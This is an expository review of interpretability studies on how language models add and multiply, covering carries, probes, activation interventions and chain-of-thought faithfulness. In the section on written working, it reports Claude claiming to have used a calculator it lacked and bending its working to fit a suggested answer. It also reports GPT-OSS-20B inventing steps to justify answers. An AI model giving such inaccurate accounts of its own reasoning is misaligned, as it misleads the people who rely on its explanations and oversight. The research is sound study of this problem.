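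Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the digits of the answer from the models' activations just before the models generated the hundreds digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the probes predicted the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, and their accuracy on the units digit was below 24% in every layer. But the units affect the hundreds digit only through whether they produce a carry. A probe for the carry would be a better test, because a model could represent the carry without representing the units digit.

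The researchers then changed neurons associated with the tens column in Gemma-2-9B. While the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from 347 + 482 = 829, in which the tens produce a carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by 48.8. Information from the tens column therefore affects the hundreds digit, as the account requires. This result doesn't rule out a weaker effect from the units.

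The account also predicts that models will have more trouble adding several numbers, because larger carries are possible. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28. The carry from the units could be as high as 3, so the tens total could be anywhere from 28 to 31, and the carry into the hundreds either 2 or 3. The model therefore has to guess between 8 and 9 as the first digit. The predicted accuracy for that digit drops to 88% with four numbers, 66% with eight and 54% with eleven. Across 5,000 problems for each number of operands, the accuracy of Mistral and the two Gemma models followed the predicted decline closely but fell below it with eight to ten operands.

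Llama 3, which can write three digits as one token, has the same difficulty at the boundary between tokens. When adding two six-digit numbers, Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right 79% of the time with no carries and 67% with a carry from the hundreds. When the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016, accuracy was only 48%. The model also makes many errors unrelated to carries, since it got the thousands digit wrong 21% of the time even without them.

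### Other procedures with the same errors

Several procedures can produce close-carry errors, so these errors alone don't show which one a model uses. A model doing long addition could make them by mishandling a carried 1, but a model that looks only one column ahead would make them too, and so would one that estimates the size of the carry.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop this last possibility in *The Shape of Addition*. They suggest that a model adds the digits in the current column but estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. A small error in the model's estimate doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 0.99 it can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. The close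 carries are the cases where the column total is 9, which gives a carry potential between 0.9 and 1, or 10, which gives one between 1 and 1.1.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors clustered around whole-number values of the carry potential. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 accounted for most of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80).

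The fit of (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If errors depend on the carry potential, some close carries are riskier than others, but in random sums the riskier ones can occur anywhere, so the error rate averaged over many problems could be much the same at every close carry. Matched problems would be more informative. The table shows the rate of wrong hundreds digits that each explanation predicts for three sums with a tens total of 9. The last column uses the noise level from Qwen3-4B.

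| Problem | Carry potential at the hundreds | Slip at a close carry | One-column lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 + 250 = 391 | 0.91 | p | 50% | 4% |
| 147 + 252 = 399 | 0.99 | p | 50% | 42% |
| 148 + 249 = 397 | 0.97 | p | 0% | 27% |

The third problem tests the lookahead account because its tens digits sum to only 8, and a carry from the units brings the total to 9. Comparing the first two problems shows whether the errors come from a noisy estimate or from a slip that is equally likely at every close carry.

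The digits after the first error can also help identify the procedure, although the close-carry rule ignores them. For 246 + 155 = 401, losing the carry from the tens gives 301, and losing the carry from the units gives 391. Baeumel and colleagues report that models that start with a wrong 3 write 391, and they explain this as the models keeping the answer close to the correct result. But 391 could also come from losing the units carry in long addition, or from combining a rough estimate with the exact last digit, which produces errors that are multiples of ten.

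Their other example is harder to explain as a slip in long addition. For 256 + 142 = 398, models that start with a wrong 4 write 400. Carrying a 1 by mistake from the tens would give 498, or 408 if the model also took the tens total to be 10. The answer 400 looks more like rounding. But each digit the model writes becomes input for the next, so it may have written the zeros because they fit well after a 4. The zeros therefore don't show how it arrived at the 4.

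Misalignment errors are more informative about estimates of size. The shifted answer to 555555 + 123456 is more than eight times the correct sum, so a model that gives it can't have relied on a good estimate of the total. But misalignment could affect either lookahead or column addition, because both have to match digits by position.

### Wrong digits in multiplication

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products, with prompts that contained only the problem. For products of two-digit numbers, the noisy carry estimate explained Qwen3.5-2B's errors less well than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Even so, accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose.

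When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even). This was true of 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits. The rate expected by chance is 44.4%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. For 47 × 36 = 1692, a model with this pattern would be far more likely to write 1672 than 1682.

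A carry that is off by 1 always turns an odd digit into an even one or the reverse, so it can't explain these errors. Long multiplication also involves larger carries, and losing a carry of 2 or 4 would keep an odd digit odd. But it would be strange for a model to lose almost only even carries. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. They propose testing this with probes and activation patching.

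The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The last two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so many of their wrong digits may have been close to guesses. In the two highest columns of the longest products, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by 1. Either a mistaken carry or a slightly inaccurate estimate of the product's size would explain this.

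## What a model's written working and explanations reveal

When a model's errors fit several procedures, one can also ask it to explain an answer it has already given, read the working it writes before answering, or measure which description of a method it assigns the highest probability. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, though working written beforehand may have. A description may get a high probability only because the model's training text contained many like it.

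### Explaining 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with what happened inside the network. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the output of Claude's MLP layers. This network uses 30 million "features", of which only about 235 are active at a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method in detail.

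They then replaced the MLP neurons with the features, kept Claude's own attention patterns, and added correction terms for whatever the features missed. This replacement model let them calculate how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer. The result was a large graph of connections, which they cut down to the most important ones and grouped by hand. To find out what each feature does when Claude adds, they recorded its activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

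For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path in the graph estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to features for a sum near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths activate features for sums ending in 95, and Claude writes 95. Neither path needs to carry a 1, because the estimate of 92 already includes what the units add to the total. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a third path, of medium precision.

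The features for pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, work like entries in a table of stored sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature switches on when its total input passes a threshold. If the network has only brought the two operands together, this total is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Writing it as F(a, b), we get

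F(1, 4) + F(2, 3) = F(1, 3) + F(2, 4)

A feature that detects a sum of 5 by adding one input for each number and applying a threshold must switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold, although neither equals 5. The network therefore can't detect a particular sum in one step and needs features for narrower combinations first.

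The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself by reversing the activity of some features. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the path for rough size stayed mostly intact, but the answer changed to 98, which has the same tens digit as before and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 changed the answer to 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

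The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't mention addition. In a list of references, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

They then asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the new wording had not made Claude switch to column addition. Claude was right that the last digit comes from 6 and 9, but none of the features they describe carries a 1 into the tens.

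A model's explanation of how it did a sum can differ from the method it used. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this may be because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own method for adding within a forward pass, without such hints.

The study has several limits, most of which Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The features reproduce the MLP layers with an error of about 22%, and the graphs don't show why attention heads move the information they do. The graphs could therefore miss a carrying mechanism, although the changed answers show that the two paths do affect the result. The study also examines Claude's explanation of just one sum,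 so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and the researchers suspect that more advanced models may have more insight into their own processes.

### Working that fits the answer

A model's written working can be misleading even when it comes before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude solved a problem that required √0.64, and found that it did take the square root of 64 on the way to its answer. But Claude can't work out cos(23423) directly. In one response to a problem that required this value, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph for that response showed no sign of a calculation.

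In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt said that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine, because 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working changed to reach those answers. In the square root problem, Claude reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

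Researchers can test whether a model's written working is part of its calculation by checking whether the steps are correct and whether the answer depends on them. In tests by Barman and colleagues, most of Qwen3-32B's correct sums didn't match the result of its written steps.

### Written addition after further training

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton studied how further training affects written addition. The open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct has versions available from three successive training stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, preference training, it learns to favour the better of two responses. In the third, reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for responses that pass an automatic check, such as having the correct answer.

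Dalton gave each version 384 sums of two-, four- or six-digit numbers, once asking only for the answer and once asking for step-by-step working. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the problems for which a version completed both responses:

| Version | Problems compared | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 383 | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| After preference training | 312 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
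| After reinforcement learning (final version) | 291 | 86.9 | 93.1 |

Only the final version's gain from working is statistically significant. On 290 problems that both versions completed, the final version gained 6.2 percentage points and the fine-tuned version gained 2.4, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance. The final version often failed to finish its working on six-digit sums, and its 93.1% figure excludes the unfinished problems.

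Dalton doesn't mark individual steps, so we can't tell how often a correct answer followed from faulty working. But swapping the working between versions shows how useful it was as a whole. On 100 shorter sums, the fine-tuned and final versions each received both versions' working, cut off just before the final answer. With the fine-tuned version's working, the fine-tuned version got 89% right and the final version got 91%. With the final version's working, they got 96% and 95%. The later training seems to have improved the working itself more than the model's ability to use it.

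The models got 99% and 98% of these sums right without working, but working strongly affected their answers when it was present. When Dalton cut it off after two thirds and asked for the sum, accuracy fell to about 20%. On ten problems that both versions could answer correctly without working, the fine-tuned version's working led to a wrong answer. Given this faulty working, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. The answer can therefore depend on the working, but the models may have taken it from the last few lines rather than calculated it from the steps.

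To test particular steps, Dalton stopped the attention heads from reading parts of the working while a model continued it. Hiding a statement that uses a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", was hardly more disruptive than hiding a random statement. Also hiding the statement before it, where the carry usually arises, lowered the final version's accuracy much more, from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding two random statements lowered it to 78.6%. The fine-tuned version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.1% with the two carry statements hidden, and to 89.3% with two random statements hidden. So the models seem to use the written carry, and can often recover it if only one of the two statements is missing.

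These figures need some caution. Hiding both statements also led to wrong digits in other columns and left more responses unfinished, so the lost carry may not explain the whole drop. The sample is small too. (Dalton lists 51 problems for this experiment, but all of the percentages fit 28 problems and 92.9% isn't possible with 51.)

Dalton also compared sums with different kinds of carry, combining the responses with and without working. Sums with a carry through every column were the easiest, with 96.8% to 100% correct depending on the version. The hardest were sums whose digits make carries look likely but don't produce a long chain of them, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct. This is surprising for column addition, where a longer chain gives more chances for mistakes. But some long-chain sums may be easy for other reasons. For example, the test includes 9999 + 1, which also appears in the model's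 post-training data.

When the models wrote the answer from right to left, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% for the fine-tuned version and from 85.9% to 56.9% for the final one, even though that order should suit a model that adds in columns. Both results again combine responses with and without working, and the right-to-left test used different sums. The models may also have found the correct answer and then reversed it incorrectly, so the drop doesn't rule out column addition.

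### Changing a written step

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed individual numbers in the written working of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This model tends to split the second number when it adds. For 111 + 435, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. It then states the sum and copies it into the answer.

The researchers produced 256 pieces of working in this format with different numbers, then changed a number in each and looked at what the model wrote next. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. If it writes 541, it must be getting the result from something other than the written number.

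On average over five steps, the model wrote the result that fitted the changed number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the changed one about half the time and otherwise gave the original. Kang and colleagues conclude that when the model gave the original sum, it had determined its answer independently of the working. However, the model could still read the original problem and the earlier steps, so it may have detected the change and recalculated the sum.

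They also let the model continue freely after a change. They sorted 60 of the continuations by hand and had a language model sort all 3,072:

| What the model did | Example | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | Questions 112 + 100 = 812 and changes it to 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to the answer | Answers 827 to 252 + 175 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
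| Added a step that made the error fit | Turns 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer despite the working | Reaches 601 for 148 + 753 but answers 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The last two kinds of response look like attempts to justify an answer the model already had. The corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have checked the faulty step by itself or found that the step didn't lead to an answer it already had.

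Because the model so often detects the error, the experiment may change the process it is meant to measure. Kang and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations at different layers instead of changing the text. For the step 511 + 30, changes in layers 5 to 19 led the model to write the result that fitted the new number, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency, after which the model relies on other information. If so, 39.3% underestimates how often the model uses the steps in unaltered working.

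The same kind of test is possible with multiplication. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that replacing intermediate values often changed the final answer as expected. This worked less often than in dynamic programming problems, where the solution is built from the solutions to smaller problems. In some of the failures, the model added the partial products incorrectly or miscopied one of them. In others it took a shortcut, usually because one of the factors was 0 or 1. An unexpected answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model ignored the changed value.

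### Which method sounds most natural

Balter and colleagues tested whether models preferred one method over another without letting them write anything. In their forced-completion test, they gave two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, a multiplication problem followed by a prewritten opening that described a method. One opening for column multiplication described starting with the ones digits. Openings for the other methods described splitting one factor into place-value parts, or using a nearby round number and then compensating. Each method had several openings, none of which contained numbers from the problem.

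The researchers measured how improbable the model found each opening. If an opening has T tokens x₁, …, x_T, its loss is

ℓ = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_T)]

where p(xₜ) is the probability of token t given the problem and the tokens before it. They then subtracted the loss of a neutral opening, "Let me solve this multiplication problem step by step". A negative difference means that the model finds the method's opening more natural than the neutral one. A difference of +1.47 means that its tokens are, on (geometric) average, only about 23% as probable.

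The test used a set of 1,000 problems, each designed to favour one method. Unlike arithmetic load, which gives each problem a single score, the researchers' cost formulas give it a separate score for each method. Rounding is cheapest for 49 × 51, splitting for 47 × 60, and columns for 87 × 96. They kept only problems where one method was clearly the cheapest, and set aside 144 of them for the results below. The table shows the loss relative to the neutral opening, with the problem given as text or as an image:

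| Method | 30B, text | 30B, image | 235B, text | 235B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | −0.51 | +0.92 | +1.47 | +1.46 |
| Rounding | −0.44 | +1.65 | +1.88 | +2.21 |
| Columns | −0.44 | +0.98 | +2.34 | +2.27 |

Splitting has the lowest loss of the three methods in every column, and Balter and colleagues conclude that the models favour it. But for the 235B model, all three methods have higher loss than the neutral opening. For the 30B model, they have lower loss than the neutral opening only with text, where the losses for the three methods are almost equal.

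If the test revealed which method a model chooses for a problem, the opening with the lowest loss should usually be the one the problem was designed for. For the 30B model, it was in 34.0% of problems presented as text and 33.3% of those presented as images. For the 235B model, it was in 28.5% and 30.6%. Balter and colleagues don't state a chance rate, but picking one of the three methods at random would give 33.3%. Always picking splitting would give about the same, because the problems fall into three groups of roughly equal size. With 144 problems, random picks would usually match between 26% and 41% of the time, so none of the four results differs clearly from chance.

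When the researchers reworded the openings, the match rates changed by only a few points, which they take as evidence that the test measures more than familiar wording. But a match rate at chance would stay at chance with any wording, so the small change is no evidence of a stable preference.

The numbers in a problem somewhat influence which opening the model favors. On problems that make rounding look easier than it is, the 30B model gave the rounding opening 34.5% of the probability instead of 26.5%. An equal split among the four openings, including the neutral one, would give each 25%.

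Another test checked whether the models gave a correct step a higher probability than a similar but incorrect one. When problems were given as text, both models always did, whichever method the step belonged to. The models can therefore tell correct steps from incorrect ones in all three methods, so this result does not show which method they use. Balter and colleagues say that the forced-completion test measures how well a description fits the model's predictions and does not directly reveal its internal algorithm.

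### Training a model to use one method

Balter and colleagues also tried to make the models use a particular method. For each method, they trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the otherwise unchanged model, on roughly 850 worked examples. They tested each adapter on the 144 problems, which gave 432 comparisons per model. In the 30B model, the adapters changed whether the answer was correct in 114 cases, and 113 of these changes were from correct to incorrect. In the 235B model, 117 of 121 changes were from correct to incorrect.

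One explanation is that the models already use a suitable method for each problem, so forcing them to use a single method does harm. This is less convincing given a control experiment in which the researchers trained another adapter on the general style of worked solutions, without any particular multiplication method. Almost all of its effects on correctness were harmful too. The researchers acknowledge that training on artificial examples may have disrupted the models' arithmetic in general.

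They also compared how the adapters changed the weights, using a similarity score that is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 30B model, the average similarity was 0.11 between adapters for different methods and 0.26 between adapters from separate training runs on the same method. In the 235B model, the averages were 0.04 and 0.15. Balter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the methods rely on distinct sets of weights. But the adapters learned to write different kinds of text, which could require different weight changes even if the original model multiplied in the same way every time.

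## Decoding intermediate results from a model's activations

If a model computes a carry while answering 36 + 59 in a single forward pass, the carry exists only in its activations, because the model writes no steps. Researchers use linear probes to look for such intermediate results.

### A probe for one carry

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents the carry out of the units column. In 36 + 59 the units sum to 15, so the carry is 1. In 32 + 51 they sum to 3, so it is 0. We run the model on 1,000 sums and record the residual stream at "=" after a chosen layer. In Llama 3 8B, each recording h is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each of them by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

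P(carry) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant to make the correct labels as probable as possible, without changing the language model. We then measure how often the probe is right on new sums. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the carry becomes readable.

Of the 100 pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so a probe that always predicts "no carry" is right on 55% of random sums. Researchers either compare a probe's accuracy with a baseline like this or choose the sums so that exactly half have a carry.

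### Controls

Testing on new sums is essential because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels for 800 training sums, even random ones. But a random split isn't strict enough for the units carry, because there are only 100 pairs of units digits. 800 random sums will contain practically all of them, so a probe that has learned each pair separately will pass the test. Holding out certain numbers altogether, or every sum with the units digits 6 and 9, is a harder test.

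Random labels show how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced this control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For the carry, one could toss a coin for each pair of units digits and use the result as the label for every sum with that pair. The model has no reason to represent the coin tosses, so any success comes from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

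selectivity = accuracy on the true labels − accuracy on the random labels

A simpler control is to shuffle the true labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for a parity task were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes with shuffled labels were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time.

A probe can pass both controls and still mislead, because it may calculate the carry itself. Suppose the activations contain the two units digits, each as a position along its own direction. A linear probe can add the positions and subtract 9.5. For 6 and 9 this gives 5.5, which is positive, so the probe outputs "carry". It would be right every time, even if the network never computed a carry.

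One way to check for this is to choose a quantity that a linear probe can't calculate from separate operands, such as whether their sum is odd or even. If the activations hold the two digits separately, the probe, like a single feature in Claude's network, can't put both 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 above its threshold while putting both 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 below it. If the probe classifies all four sums correctly, the network must already have combined the digits. The last digit of a sum also works, because it determines whether the sum is odd or even.

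### Readable operands without a readable sum

Barman and colleagues tested for such quantities in the Llama-3.2-1B model that they had trained further on sums of up to 15 digits. They took 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, trained linear probes on three quarters of them and tested on the rest. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent, after ordinary training and after training with their numerical representations of the operands:

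| Quantity | Chance | Ordinary training | With numerical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 10 | 87.0 | 99.6 |
| Last digit of the second number | 10 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Sum odd or even | 50 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Remainder of the sum after division by 5 | 20 | 25.4 | 95.8 |
| Last digit of the sum | 10 | 12.7 | 84.8 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 1 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

After ordinary training, the probe easily reads the operands' last digits but can barely read the sum's last digit. Yet the model correctly answers 94% of sums within its training range. About half of the sums in the probe data are below 1,000, and Llama models write each of these as a single token, so the model must determine the last digit before it writes any of the answer. The digit is probably present in a form, or at a layer, that this probe doesn't read.

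The numerical training made the last digit readable, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. Barman and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their results don't show whether the model uses the remainders.

### The order in which quantities appear

If a model adds in steps, some quantities should become readable at earlier layers than others. Yao Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for this order in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and correctly answers 97% of sums of one- to six-digit numbers. Yan trained a separate probe for each layer on the activations at the last position of prompts such as "Calculate: 347 + 231 = ", and tested each probe on the 20% of problems held out from training.

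| What the probe has to identify | Where it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Whether the first number is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second | Early layers for two-digit numbers; by layer 14 for four-digit numbers |
| A carry in the units, tens or hundreds | Rises from layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| Which of ten neighbouring sums is correct, such as 500 to 509 | Rises sharply around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
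| Each digit of a three-digit sum | High accuracy only after about layer 28 |

Yan also translated the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. The correct sum first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yan concludes that the model recognises the structure of the problem, computes carries and the sum, represents the sum's digits, and finally prepares the output.

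The probes support this order less well than the table suggests. Yan describes the comparison of the two numbers as recognising the formula's structure, but a linear probe can compare two sizes by itself, as it can when it predicts the sign of a subtraction. The timing of the sum is also puzzling, because picking the right sum from 500 to 509 only requires identifying its units digit, yet the probes for separate digits needed about nine more layers. Yan used 4,000 problems for each range of sums but only 1,000 for the digits, and within a narrow range a probe can rely on the sum's overall size. The layer at which each probe succeeded may therefore partly reflect how easy its task was.

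The rise in carry accuracy also has two possible explanations. The model may compute the carries between layers 14 and 19, or attention heads may just have moved the operands' digits to the last position by then, and the probe could compute the carries from those digits. Probing for the operands' digits at the same layers would help distinguish the two explanations. Yan acknowledges that the probes don't show what the model uses, and ran no interventions.

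### A circle for each decimal digit

Probes can also reveal the form in which a model represents a number. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B single numbers up to 2,000 and trained a probe for each digit. The probe finds two directions in the activations that place digit t of a base-b number on a circle, at the point

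(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

In base 10 the digits are evenly spaced around the circle, with 9 next to 0. On 200 numbers held out from training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Among the other bases, tested as a control, base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and none of the rest exceeded 16%. Probes that used a single circle for the whole number almost always failed. The base 10 result is more striking for Llama, because its tokens don't show the separate digits.

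The models' errors led Levy and Geva to look for separate digits. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a wrong answer such as 633 or 823 is more likely than 831 or 834. If the model slightly misestimated the total, its answer should be close to 833. An estimate combined with an exact last digit could produce 823, but 633 is too far off to come from a good estimate.

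Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these circles by changing its activations. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the 7 in 375, for example, should change the answer to 325. Llama gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change along a straight line representing the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model therefore uses the digit circles to some extent, but probably has other information about the number too. The test only required the model to repeat a number from the prompt, so it doesn't show how the model combines two numbers or handles a carry.

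### A continuous carry

The carry potential that Wen and colleagues proposed to explain off-by-one errors is a continuous quantity that gives the true carry when rounded down. To look for it inside Qwen3-4B, they trained probes on the last layer's activations while the model wrote the fifth digit of sums of three ten-digit numbers. They balanced the data separately for each quantity:

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
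|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column's total, without the carry | 98.6% |
| Carry into the column | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.4% |

A map of the activations also showed groups for the ten output digits, each containing separate strands for carries of 0, 1 and 2. States with a carry potential just below a whole number lay near the next digit's group, as expected if the model tracked a continuous quantity.

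But the carry potential is a weighted sum of the operands' digits. At the hundreds place, for example, each tens digit counts for 0.1 and each units digit for 0.01. A linear probe could therefore calculate the carry potential from the digits even if the model doesn't, whether or not the data is balanced.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea by intervention. They took columns whose total ends in 3 and found the average activation for a carry of 1, which leads to the digit 4, and for a carry of 2, which leads to 5. Adding enough of the difference between these averages to an activation changed the model's choice between 4 and 5. Wrong answers near the boundary changed with a smaller push than typical correct answers did. However, the two averages also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so at the last layer, moving towards the average for 5 should make 5 more likely whether or not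 the direction represents a carry. The published test also covers only one kind of column at one position.

In another test, Wen and colleagues combined the probes' readings of the column total and the carry potential, and replaced the model's digit when it didn't fit those readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. The share was 96.0% with the true carry and the probe's column total, but 90.5% with the true column total and the probe's carry, so the carry was harder to recover. They regard the correction as causal evidence for their account. But the correction replaces the answer from outside the model, so it shows that the activations contain useful information without showing that the model computes with it.

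### Predicting errors

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be wrong. They gave three-digit sums to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and read its activations at "=", just before it wrote the hundreds digit. They used 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers, and held out 30% for testing.

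In the last layers, the best probes predicted the model's next digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. One signal can't explain both results, because a probe that always predicted the model's own digit would match the correct one on only half of the problems. A probe that placed the digits on a straight line did poorly, while one that placed them on a circle did about as well as more flexible probes, which fits the circular digit representations that Levy and Geva describe.

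To check whether the probes did the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues tried to read the operands at layer 5. Probes with a hidden layer read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but similar probes could read the sum's hundreds digit reliably only much later in the network. This is better evidence than the final accuracy alone that the probes didn't do the addition. It isn't decisive, because layer 5 may represent the operands in a form that makes addition hard to learn from 560 training problems. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

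Most of their error detectors were more than 90% accurate in later layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on the written steps of addition problems from GSM8K. When a detector flagged a step, the researchers asked the model to redo it. This corrected at most 11.8% of the flagged errors.

A probe can predict errors without detecting their cause. The non-instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B makes many more errors in the hundreds digit when the tens digits sum to 9. A probe that detected only this pattern could predict errors well above chance without identifying either the correct answer or a faulty carry. Comparing right and wrong answers to problems with the same kind of carry would control for this. Sun and colleagues didn't change the activations, so it is still unclear whether the signals they found affect the answer.

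### Quantities that share directions

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a quantity from others that depend on the same digits. They studied addition and multiplication of numbers up to 99 in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using only problems the models answered correctly. They looked for 108 quantities, including digits, carries and partial products, at "=" in five layers of each model.

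A quantity counted as decodable if the average activation differed more between its values than it did when the labels were shuffled 1,000 times. Of 1,620 combinations of model, operation, layer and quantity, 89% passed this test. But between 78% and 91% of pairs of quantities, depending on the model and operation, shared directions more than chance would predict. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the units product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the answer's last digit, 1, and the carry, 2, so a probe for the digit or the carry could be detecting the product instead.

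The researchers then fitted geometric shapes to the activations, most often a spiral whose radius changes. To test whether a shape belonged to a particular quantity, they removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. For the units carry in addition, the related quantities are the two units digits and their total. If the shape then stood out more clearly, they counted it as the quantity's own. Otherwise, they counted it as inherited from the related quantities. Across 1,330 cases, including repeats with rescaled or otherwise adjusted activations, 81% of the shapes were inherited. Carries and answer digits had no shape of their own in any of 217 cases.

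The models may still compute a carry. The units carry depends only on the total of the units digits, so removing the directions for that total should also remove most of what a probe finds for the carry. Kumar and colleagues expected the last digit of a product to count as inherited for the same reason.

Their interventions confirm that the models use many of the directions. When they replaced the activations along a probe's directions with their average, accuracy fell by a mean of 12.6 percentage points. It fell by 7.7 points when they replaced only the activations along the directions that the shape occupies. This narrower replacement clearly affected the score of the correct answer in 42% of the cases with inherited shapes and 41% of those with shapes of their own. Because quantities share directions, though, a change aimed at a carry may also damage the model's information about the digits.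 Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, for decodability, shape, ownership and effect on the answer.

### Why steps are hard to trace

A probe may find a step that the network doesn't perform. Column addition carries a 1 in 36 + 59, for example, but the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses don't. A probe could still tell whether the units produce a carry, because the model's features for pairs such as 6 and 9 contain enough information to determine this.

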